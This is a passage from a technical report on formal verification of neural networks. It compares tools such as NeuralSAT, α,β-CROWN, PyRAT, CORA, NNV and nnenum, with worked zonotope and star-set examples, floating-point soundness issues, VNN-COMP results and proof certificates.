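α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same 51 queries. But to make the benchmark hard, the researchers had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds. They did not remove the queries that were easy for NeuralSAT, which gave it an advantage. On the study's four other benchmarks, the improved NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

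### The 2025 version

The most detailed comparison of the current tool with α,β-CROWN is in *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). It covers 12 benchmarks from the 2024 competition, with 500 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN ran twice, once with the settings its developers had chosen for each benchmark and once with its default settings. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. The table gives the number of queries solved on seven of the benchmarks and in total:

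| Benchmark | Queries | NeuralSAT 2025 | NeuralSAT 2024 | α,β-CROWN, tuned | α,β-CROWN, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 113 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 153 | 129 | 155 | 142 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 182 | 145 | 183 | 179 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,059 | 1,018 | 1,059 | 1,047 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 8 |
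| Indoor camera movements (MetaRoom) | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Images, 7 × 250 neurons (CORA) | 360 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| All 12 benchmarks | 2,567 | 2,277 | 2,174 | 2,280 | 1,846 |

NeuralSAT and the tuned α,β-CROWN differ by only three solved queries. Both compute their bounds with methods from auto_LiRPA, a library by the α,β-CROWN team, which makes the small difference less surprising.

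Almost all of NeuralSAT's progress since 2024 comes from two changes outside the clause-learning search. On networks with many output labels, it now checks several output conditions at once, using looser bounds that need less memory, which helped on both sets of photographs. On small ReLU networks, it now tries to solve the whole query as an integer program before starting its own search, which helped on the sentences.

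About 70% of the queries that NeuralSAT left unsolved belong to the CORA benchmark, which consists of fully connected ReLU networks. All four versions solved the same number of CORA queries, although a better search ought to help on such networks.

Duong and colleagues emphasise that NeuralSAT needs no tuning, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers adjusted about ten settings per benchmark. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved 434 fewer queries, but 284 of these were on NN4Sys and MetaRoom, where it solved almost nothing. The defaults seem unsuitable for a few kinds of network rather than slightly worse everywhere. NeuralSAT chooses its methods automatically. For example, it splits the inputs if there are few of them and the neurons otherwise. This is convenient for a user with a new network, although NeuralSAT's developers also know the competition's benchmarks well.

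NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report list the same version of its code, so the lower place does not mean the tool got worse. Its developers have continued to publish related work, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) cites their papers on verification with reinforcement learning and on large GPT models.

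### Curved activation functions

The first versions of NeuralSAT accepted only ReLU. The 2025 version also supports sigmoid, tanh, sign and exponential functions, as well as softmax and max pooling. It reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files and needs a Gurobi licence.

Duong and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, and that it always finishes. As with other solvers, this assumes exact arithmetic. The proof depends on each neuron having a finite number of linear pieces, so the solver eventually runs out of combinations to try.

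This argument does not apply to the sigmoid, which remains curved whatever the solver assigns. NeuralSAT bounds the sigmoid and can return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. A network with only sigmoid neurons has no ReLU states to guess, and so no clauses about them to learn. The result then depends on how tight the bounds are and whether the network has few enough inputs to split.

### NeuralSAT and iSAT

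iSAT also learns from conflicts, but its clauses concern the bounds of variables, such as "x1 > 0.5 or x2 < 0". A NeuralSAT clause can only say which neurons are active or inactive. iSAT can therefore rule out part of an input range or part of a sigmoid's curve, and clause learning works in the same way for every function it accepts.

iSAT also has an easier time finding the cause of a conflict, because each of its bounds comes from one small constraint. NeuralSAT's bounds combine whole layers at once, which makes the causes harder to separate but the bounds themselves much tighter.

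On ReLU networks, the tighter bounds are usually more useful. For the query "can y exceed 2?", NeuralSAT reaches a final conflict after only two one-neuron clauses, while iSAT ends with a candidate solution.

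## PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute most of their bounds backward, from the output to the inputs. PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum mostly work forward. They treat the whole input region as one geometric set and compute what each layer does to it, which researchers call reachability analysis. The final set contains every output the network can produce, so if it contains no bad output, the property holds.

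Interval arithmetic does the same with boxes, but a box cannot represent the fact that two neurons depend on the same input. These tools therefore use more expressive sets, namely zonotopes and star sets.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of error terms that all its coordinates share. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, write each coordinate as

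v = c + g1·e1 + … + gm·em,

where c and the g's are constants and each e can take any value from −1 to 1. The constants differ from one coordinate to the next, but the e's are the same.

For the small ReLU network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. A linear layer only scales and adds, so a zonotope passes through it exactly:

s1 = e1 + e2, s2 = e1 − e2.

Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both neurons are unstable. For an unstable ReLU with range l to u, the usual method encloses the function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new error term to cover the gap between them. Here the slope is 0.5 and the gap is 1:

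h1 = 0.5·s1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3, h2 = 0.5·s2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

Adding the two gives

y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4,

so y lies in [−1, 3]. Plain intervals gave [0, 4]. The upper bound is better because e2 cancels, but the lower bound is worse. It comes from the line 0.5·s, which falls below zero although a ReLU never does. CROWN could choose a flat lower line instead, but zonotopes, as Kern and colleagues note, only allow parallel lines. PyRAT avoids this problem by always computing the boxes as well and intersecting the results, which gives [0, 3].

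The same construction works for the sigmoid, using the slope of the secant between the two end points. On the small sigmoid network, each neuron's output is 0.5 + 0.1904·s with an error of at most 0.0409, so y is at most 1.4626. As with CROWN's lines, one pass is enough to prove that y never exceeds 1.47.

### Star sets

A star set also has a centre and a list of directions, but the coefficients only have to satisfy some list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) sets out the operations that make stars useful:

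- A linear layer changes the centre and the directions and leaves the inequalities alone.
- Cutting the star along a plane adds one inequality.
- The star is empty exactly when its inequalities contradict each other, which linear programming can decide.

A tool can therefore handle a ReLU exactly by cutting the star in two where the weighted sum is zero. On the small network, the first star is the input square, with coefficients a1 = x1 and a2 = x2. Cutting at both neurons gives four stars:

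| Added inequalities | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| a1 + a2 ≥ 0, a1 − a2 ≥ 0 | 2·a1 | 0 to 2 |
| a1 + a2 ≥ 0, a1 − a2 ≤ 0 | a1 + a2 | 0 to 2 |
| a1 + a2 ≤ 0, a1 − a2 ≥ 0 | a1 − a2 | 0 to 2 |
| a1 + a2 ≤ 0, a1 − a2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their union is [0, 2], the exact range. The upper bound is 4 with intervals, 3 with a zonotope and 2 with exact stars.

These are the four combinations of active and inactive neurons from the beginning of the report. In a larger network, a tool that cuts stars layer by layer drops each empty one as soon as it appears, so it usually keeps far fewer than 2^n stars, though the number can still grow exponentially. The approximate version keeps a single star and adds Planet's triangle for each unstable neuron, which gives [0, 3] here. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, introduced both versions. Both are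 sound, but only the exact one is complete.

### PyRAT

CEA, a French public research organisation, has been developing PyRAT since 2019. Besides boxes and plain zonotopes, PyRAT supports constrained and hybrid zonotopes. A constrained zonotope adds the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s for each unstable neuron, which reduces the region between the parallel lines to a triangle. PyRAT bounds such a set with multipliers, as β-CROWN does, so it needs no linear programming solver. A hybrid zonotope also has error terms that can only be −1 or 1. These can encode whether each neuron is active, so the set can describe a ReLU network exactly, but finding its bounds requires solving an integer program.

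If the first analysis is inconclusive, PyRAT splits either the inputs or the neurons. Lemesle and colleagues compared the options on four sets of queries. The first network detects failures in the lines that moor offshore platforms, and the last classifies photographs:

| Properties proved | Mooring lines (4 queries, 7 inputs) | Aircraft taxiing (60 queries, 4 inputs) | ACAS Xu (186 queries, 5 inputs) | Photographs (100 queries, 3,072 inputs) |
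|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotopes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 0 | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Plain, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 133 | – |
| Constrained, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained, splitting neurons | 4 | 19 | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

Some of the remaining queries have counterexamples, including at least 47 on ACAS Xu and 12 on the photographs. Splitting the inputs works best when there are four or five of them, since the taxiing networks can have up to 500 unstable neurons. With 3,072 inputs, splitting them proves nothing extra. Hybrid zonotopes proved all four mooring properties in about 6 seconds, while the next fastest method to do so took about 95. But that network has only 75 hidden neurons, and on larger ones the integer programs took too long.

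A tighter set isn't always worth the extra computation. On the hardest mooring property, PyRAT needed 10,113 analyses with plain zonotopes and 2,967 with constrained ones, splitting inputs in both cases. But each constrained analysis took about five times as long, so plain zonotopes were faster over the four properties. On ACAS Xu, the constrained version was both faster and more successful.

PyRAT also uses the shared error terms to compare outputs. Lemesle and colleagues give the example

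y0 = 3·e1 + 2·e2 − 2, y1 = e1 + 2·e2,

where the property is that y0 never exceeds y1. The separate ranges are [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], which settle nothing. But y0 − y1 is 2·e1 − 2, which is never positive. PyRAT therefore adds a layer that computes such differences. According to Ladner and colleagues, its zonotopes also helped with the new VNN-LIB 2.0 queries that relate several inputs or networks, presumably for the same reason.

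In a project with Airbus, PyRAT verified versions of the ACAS Xu networks that compute mostly with 8-bit integers. Converting a number to an integer is a step function, and PyRAT encloses the steps with another error term. PyRAT can also account for its own rounding errors on CPUs, but not on GPUs.

### CORA

CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the error terms. The input set and the output set are two shadows of the same cube, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the inputs. CORA's verifier therefore uses the error terms to work out which inputs could still be unsafe.

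Take the query "can y exceed 2.5?" on the small ReLU network. The zonotope says that

e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 > 2.5.

The last two terms on the left add at most 1, so e1 must be above 0.5. Since e1 is x1, CORA can discard every input with x1 ≤ 0.5 and start again with the rest. Both weighted sums now lie between −0.5 and 2, the error terms shrink, and y is at most 2.4, which proves the property without a split. Planet got the same numbers with linear programming, but CORA needs only matrix operations.

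As with Planet, a threshold of exactly 2 still requires splitting. CORA can split both inputs and neurons, and applies the narrowing to every part.

If the output set still overlaps the bad region, CORA looks for a counterexample by setting each error term to the end of its range that pushes the output furthest into that region. For the question "can y exceed 1.5?", this gives x1 = 1, where the network outputs 2. On a set of sentence classifiers (safeNLP), this method found 647 counterexamples within 50 iterations, while a standard gradient-based attack found 257.

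Koller and colleagues also measured the effect of narrowing:

| | ACAS Xu, without narrowing | with | Sentences, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest run | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Queries solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

With narrowing, the longest iteration on ACAS Xu took about 2.6 times as long, so the time fell by less than the number of subproblems. The graphics processor matters at least as much. On a laptop, CORA solved 95.7% of the ACAS Xu queries when it handled one subproblem at a time on the main processor, and 99.5% when it handled batches of 1,024 on the graphics processor. The longest run on the queries that every version solved fell from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds.

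### NNV

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, is the main tool built on star sets. It starts with cheap methods and moves to exact ones only when it has to. In the 2025 and 2026 competitions it usually went through these steps:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample.
2. Push a loose approximate star through the network.
3. Try a tighter approximation, which first uses zonotopes to find the stable neurons, so that fewer linear programs remain.
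4. Split the stars exactly, if the network is small enough.

The exact step can return all counterexamples at once, because each star is still linked to the inputs it came from. If the question is whether y can exceed 1.5, the first star in the table above is narrowed to the region where x1 > 0.75 and x2 lies between −x1 and x1. Every input in that region is a counterexample, and the remaining counterexamples come from the other stars. Such regions can show an engineer whether a network fails in one corner of the input space or across a large part of it.

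NNV also has a mode for networks too large for any of these steps. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the results of random samples into a probability bound. In the simplest form of the method, you run the network on 999 random inputs and note the largest output. The chance that one more random input gives a larger output is then at most 1 in 1,000. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

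This is much weaker than a proof, because the samples can miss rare outputs, as random tests of the small ReLU network usually do. The statement about the next random input would still be correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. An "unsatisfiable" answer from this mode shouldn't count as a certificate in the sense used here.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV. One new type of star represents small changes to the weights, so the user can check whether a property still holds under them. Other new types represent videos and graph neural networks. Vanderbilt also develops a Python successor called n2v, which is fully open source and doesn't need MATLAB.

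### nnenum

Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University develops nnenum, which handles only ReLU networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as a faster implementation of NNV's exact method. The tool follows the ReLU cases one path at a time, and because the paths are independent, many processor cores can share the work.

To avoid enumerating every case, nnenum first tries to close whole branches with approximations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists the levels in order: three types of zonotope, then a star with triangles, then splitting. After a split, nnenum tries the approximations again on each half, so the small network takes the same three cases as with α,β-CROWN.

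nnenum works well on networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. It works less well on large image networks, because they have many more unstable neurons and nnenum does not use a GPU.

The group's newer tool, vibecheck, does use one. It combines zonotopes and stars with integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, and came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

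### Activations, completeness and licences

| | Activation functions | Complete for ReLU networks | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor and others | yes, when splitting | closed source, free academic licence for research |
| CORA | any function applied neuron by neuron, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | not claimed in its 2025 or 2026 competition entry | public code, needs MATLAB |
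| NNV | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | yes, with exact stars | public code, needs MATLAB |
| nnenum | ReLU, and max pooling rewritten as ReLUs | yes | public code, Gurobi optional |

As with the other solvers, completeness assumes unlimited time and exact arithmetic, and it does not extend to the sigmoid.

CORA can also split every ReLU, but it bounds the resulting sets with a few rounds of matrix operations instead of an exact linear program. The argument that exact stars are complete therefore does not apply directly to CORA.

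### Networks that control something

A neural network controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. The verifier therefore has to analyze the network together with the physical system it controls. iSAT was designed for this kind of problem.

A set-based tool starts with the set of possible states and passes it through the network to get the set of possible commands. It then applies a model of the system's physics to both sets to get the possible states at the next step, and repeats the process. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered by those steps.

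Analysis of the control loop gives useful bounds only if the tool tracks how each command depends on the state. Suppose x starts in [−1, 1], the controller outputs u = −0.5·x, and the next state is x + u. The real state halves at every step. Interval arithmetic bounds u by [−0.5, 0.5] and the next state by [−1.5, 1.5], and after ten steps the bound has grown to about 58. A zonotope stores x = e1 and u = −0.5·e1, so the next state is 0.5·e1, and after ten steps the bound is below 0.001.

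Stars have the same advantage. *NNV* (2020) explains that they define the state and the command by the same variables, so the relationship between the two survives each step. Earlier methods based on general polyhedra lost this relationship, and their sets grew very quickly. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019), Tran, Cai and colleagues used stars to find the whole region of starting conditions from which a car with a learned emergency-braking controller is safe. A polyhedra-based method could not prove safety.

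Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a typical test in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead suddenly slows down. For five seconds, the gap between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the tool has to work through 50 steps of the control loop.

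The equations describing a physical system can also contain curved functions, such as the sine of an angle or the square of a speed. For these problems, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which error terms can be multiplied together. If x = e1, a polynomial zonotope stores x² exactly as e1², whereas an ordinary zonotope encloses the curve between lines. CORA accepts neural network controllers with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations for these problems. A newer tool, CROWN-Reach, gets the network's bounds from the α,β-CROWN family and describes the physics with polynomials.

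iSAT instead writes all time steps into one formula, which limited Scheibler and colleagues to short runs of the inverted pendulum. A set-based tool needs only the current set to compute the next one, so it never has to solve one large formula. The sets still become more complicated, because every unstable neuron adds an error term at every step. Tools can merge error terms to save time, as PyRAT does in large networks, but this makes the set larger.

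iSAT's formula lets the solver reason backward from a crash and learn from failed attempts. A tool that only works forward accumulates error, so its set of possible states may touch the bad region even when no real crash can occur. CORA therefore simulates random runs first. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with sets, because ordinary simulation also introduces numerical errors.

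## When a verifier gives a wrong answer

An "unsatisfiable" answer can be wrong because the verifier has a bug or does not account for its own rounding errors. It can also be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the deployed program, which may compute slightly different results. A wrong "satisfiable" answer does less harm because the user can check the counterexample by running the network on it, although the result of this check can depend on the computer.

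### The network on paper and the network that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the machine rounds after every operation. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions.

Take a neuron that adds three terms, x, c and −c, where c is 16,777,216. In the common 32-bit format, the next number above c is c + 2, so the machine rounds c + 0.9 back to c. For x = 0.9:

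| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9 |
| 32-bit, (x + c) − c | 0 |
| 32-bit, x + (c − c) | 0.9 |

Suppose the output must be at least 0.05 whenever x is between 0.1 and 0.9. In exact arithmetic the output is x, so this property holds. On a machine that adds x and c first, the output is always 0, so every input in that range is a counterexample. The order of addition can change even when the network doesn't, because graphics processors split long sums into parts and software libraries differ in how they group the terms.

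Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, so their errors are much smaller. If a neuron adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

whatever the order. For a neuron that reads 784 pixels, with products that add up to 100 in absolute value, this is about 0.005. Later layers can amplify the error. A proof that the right label always wins by 2 would probably survive this, but a proof that it wins by 0.001 might not.

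### What outward rounding covers

iSAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To see what this prevents, imagine a solver that uses 32-bit numbers and has to check whether the output of the same neuron can exceed 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.9. On paper it can. With ordinary rounding, the solver computes the interval [c, c] for x + c and then [0, 0] for the output, so it "proves" a false property. With outward rounding, the upper end of x + c becomes c + 2 and the output interval becomes [0, 2]. The solver proves nothing, which is the safe result.

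With 64-bit numbers, the solver can represent c + 0.1 almost exactly. For x between 0.1 and 0.9, it computes an output range of about 0.1 to 0.9, which proves that the output is at least 0.05. Outward rounding accounts only for the solver's own rounding errors, so this proof is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the 32-bit network may still output 0.

An interval solver would also cover the network's rounding errors if it only propagated forward, performed the same operations in the same order, and used numbers no more precise than the network's. Rounding to the nearest number always gives a result between the value rounded down and the value rounded up. But iSAT does not work this way. The balanced sums that Grundt and colleagues introduced add terms in a different order from the deployed program, and backward propagation assumes that every equation holds exactly. For example,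 iSAT deduces from x + c = c that x is 0, although any x from 0 to 1 satisfies this equation on the 32-bit machine. iSAT3's special number types avoid the problem, but only for ReLU networks.

PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in the 2025 competition but on a machine with one in 2026, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

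α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and most other fast tools use ordinary rounding. Their proofs are reliable only if the slack is larger than the accumulated error, which the tools do not normally calculate. α,β-CROWN can switch to 64-bit numbers, which makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller but still gives no guarantee. A cheap precaution is to verify a slightly stricter property than necessary, for example that y stays below 2.49 when 2.5 would be acceptable.

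### Checking the quantized program itself

Small devices often run quantized networks, which store numbers with only a few bits to save energy. The rounding errors are then too large for a small safety margin. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give this example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2),

where the output must be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). The quantized version stores six binary digits after the point, so every number is a multiple of 1/64:

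| | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.749 | 0.498 | 2.745 |
| Extra digits cut off | 47/64 | 31/64 | 2.6875 |
| Rounded to the nearest multiple | 48/64 | 32/64 | 2.75 |

The property holds in exact arithmetic and when the device rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/64, but it fails when the device cuts off the extra digits. (The paper prints 2.6867 for the last case, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) A verifier therefore needs to use the device's exact rounding rule.

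Sena and colleagues therefore verify the network's source code. They write the input region as "assume" statements and the property as an "assert" statement, and give the program to a software verifier. The verifier turns the program into a formula about the actual bits, which an SMT solver decides. They replace curved activation functions with lookup tables, so the formula contains no exponentials. They also compute an interval for every variable in advance and add these intervals as assumptions, which shortens the search.

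The method settled 52 test cases, each with a proof or a counterexample, and handled networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour. These networks are small compared with those α,β-CROWN can verify. Reasoning about bits is harder than reasoning about real numbers, and the proof applies only to one program with one number format. Within those limits, the user no longer has to estimate rounding errors.

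Fast verifiers also struggle with extreme quantization. The 2026 competition included traffic-sign networks that reduce many of their numbers to −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the right answer to most benchmark queries in advance, so an "unsatisfiable" answer counts as correct if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT returned "unsatisfiable" for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. The benchmark's developers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition could not test this.

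The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids the problem by starting from 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. Each becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much as in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof, but here each clause can have a neuron that outputs 1 when it fails. For the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3", this is

ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)).

The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. It must therefore be a corner of the input box, and an input slightly off the corner is not a counterexample.

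Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the tools that entered in both years:

| | Solved in 2025 | Wrong in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CORA | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 59 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| NNV | 18 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| nnenum | 44 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 10 | 33 | 49 | 0 |

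SobolBox searches for a counterexample by sampling and optimization, and may return "unsatisfiable" without a proof if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An absence of wrong answers is weak evidence that a tool is reliable if it rarely gives a definite answer. NNV gave no wrong answers in 2026, but it also proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable queries.

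SoundnessBench is harder for tools that rely on attacks to find counterexamples. It follows *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), which describes networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. A tool that claims to prove a property with such a counterexample is unsound, at least on that query.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample for each of the 50 queries. NeuralSAT returned "unsatisfiable" for 12 of them and CORA for 18. If α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are real, those 30 answers are wrong. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, so they may have been better prepared for it than the other teams.

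The 2026 version has 60 queries, only some of which contain a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. Each tool also proved 14 properties, presumably the same ones. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and the other three gave none.

### One millionth

In 2025, NeuralSAT and CORA contradicted α,β-CROWN on 30 SoundnessBench queries, but none of these answers counted as wrong in the main results. The organizers had discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results. In the main set, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance for error when the organizers ran it on their own machine. In the other, it could fall short of a violation by up to one millionth.

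| Incorrect results | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 | Main source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentences (safeNLP) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | photographs, 100 classes |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | indoor camera movements (MetaRoom) |

The last column follows from the results for each benchmark. MetaRoom, for instance, has 100 queries. PyRAT claimed to prove 97 of them and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 5. That makes 102 answers, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least two queries. On the sentences, SobolBox claimed 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples. That makes 1,442 answers for 1,080 queries, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 362.

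The tools' answers and the number of counterexamples that earned points were the same in both sets of results. A proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct without the tolerance, but only the counterexample counted when the tolerance was applied.

Kaulen and colleagues blame floating-point rounding, which can change the output between machines. This would explain cases where the output is close to the threshold, but it's surprising that rounding would affect hundreds of counterexamples, since an attack can usually push the output well past it. Rounding the inputs may also have contributed, because attacks often move an input to the edge of the allowed box, and if the tool then rounds it when writing the file, it can end up just outside.

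The tolerance also moved NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. Without it, NNV had the best result on the benchmark of photographs with 100 classes, where it returned "unsatisfiable" for 190 of the 200 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties and found 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers became wrong. A wrong answer lost 150 points and a correct one earned 10, so NNV lost its whole score on the benchmark.

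NNV probably obtained these answers with its statistical mode. If so, this is an example of what such a mode can miss. In 2026 NNV claimed only 93 proofs on this benchmark and made no mistakes.

But a tolerance can also make a verifier give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a correct proof. In the small ReLU network, y is exactly 2 at (1, 0), but a check with a tolerance, like dReal's δ, would accept (1, 0) as a point where y exceeds 2.

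### The 2026 rules

To avoid this, Ladner and colleagues changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. They run the network on the input with a fixed software version on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any proof that contradicts it is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

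In the example with y = 2, the tool that returned (1, 0) and the tool that proved the property would both get full points. The organizers call the rule a compromise. It makes the result reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the threshold may still fail on other hardware.

The 2026 results list these numbers of wrong answers:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
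| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright and vibecheck had no wrong answers. The counts of wrong answers include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they are a poor measure of soundness. Agate, an early prototype, had a bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

NeuralSAT's error count is probably misleading too. It made 86 of its 94 errors on the sentence queries, where the same version of its code had made none in 2025. NeuralSAT found valid counterexamples for 573 of the 662 sentence queries that had them, and the 86 errors account for nearly all the rest. Most likely, NeuralSAT found counterexamples for those 86 that failed the stricter check, which is annoying for a user but far less dangerous than 86 false proofs.

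### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can reveal bugs in a verifier, but they cannot show that a particular "unsatisfiable" answer is right. To show that, the verifier can output a proof for a simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The weights are called a Farkas certificate. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

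On the small ReLU network, the query "can y exceed 2?" splits into three cases. Each needs the network's own equations and a few more lines:

| Case | Lines to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ s2/2 + 1, half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | h1 = s1, h2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | h1 = s1, h2 = s2, twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

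The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the lines add up to the result, which contradicts y > 2. The first case also uses the upper line of a triangle. That line is valid only if s2 lies between −2 and 2, so the proof must justify these bounds too.

The solver can look for the weights with fast floating-point arithmetic, and the checker can then use exact fractions. Small errors in the weights only loosen the proven bound. If the solver in the last case gives s2 = x1 − x2 a weight of 0.999 instead of 1, then 0.001·s2 is left over. This is at most 0.002, so the proof shows only that y ≤ 2.002, which rules out y > 2.5 but not y > 2.

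Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time.

The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property, so a proof would have about that many cases. With one weight for each of a network's roughly 305 equations, the proof would take up about 3.7 gigabytes, or 90 megabytes per network. Checking a case takes about 13,000 multiplications, one per network weight, so checking them all takes about 20 billion. A processor could do this in under a minute with floating-point numbers. Exact fractions might take a hundred times as long, which is still much less than the 110 hours Reluplex needed. These are rough estimates, and they leave out the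 proofs of the neurons' bounds.

A shorter proof can list only the splits, but the checker must then do the arithmetic. NeuralSAT's developers take this approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). Their format is a tree of active and inactive neurons, so other verifiers that split on ReLUs can use it too.

Many tools first simplify a network and then verify the simpler version. A proof about the simpler network applies to the original only if the simplification is correct. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the proof in two. One part shows that the simplified network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the original satisfies it if the simplified network does.

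The checker can also have bugs, but it is much smaller than a verifier, so people can realistically prove it correct. Researchers have written a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct.

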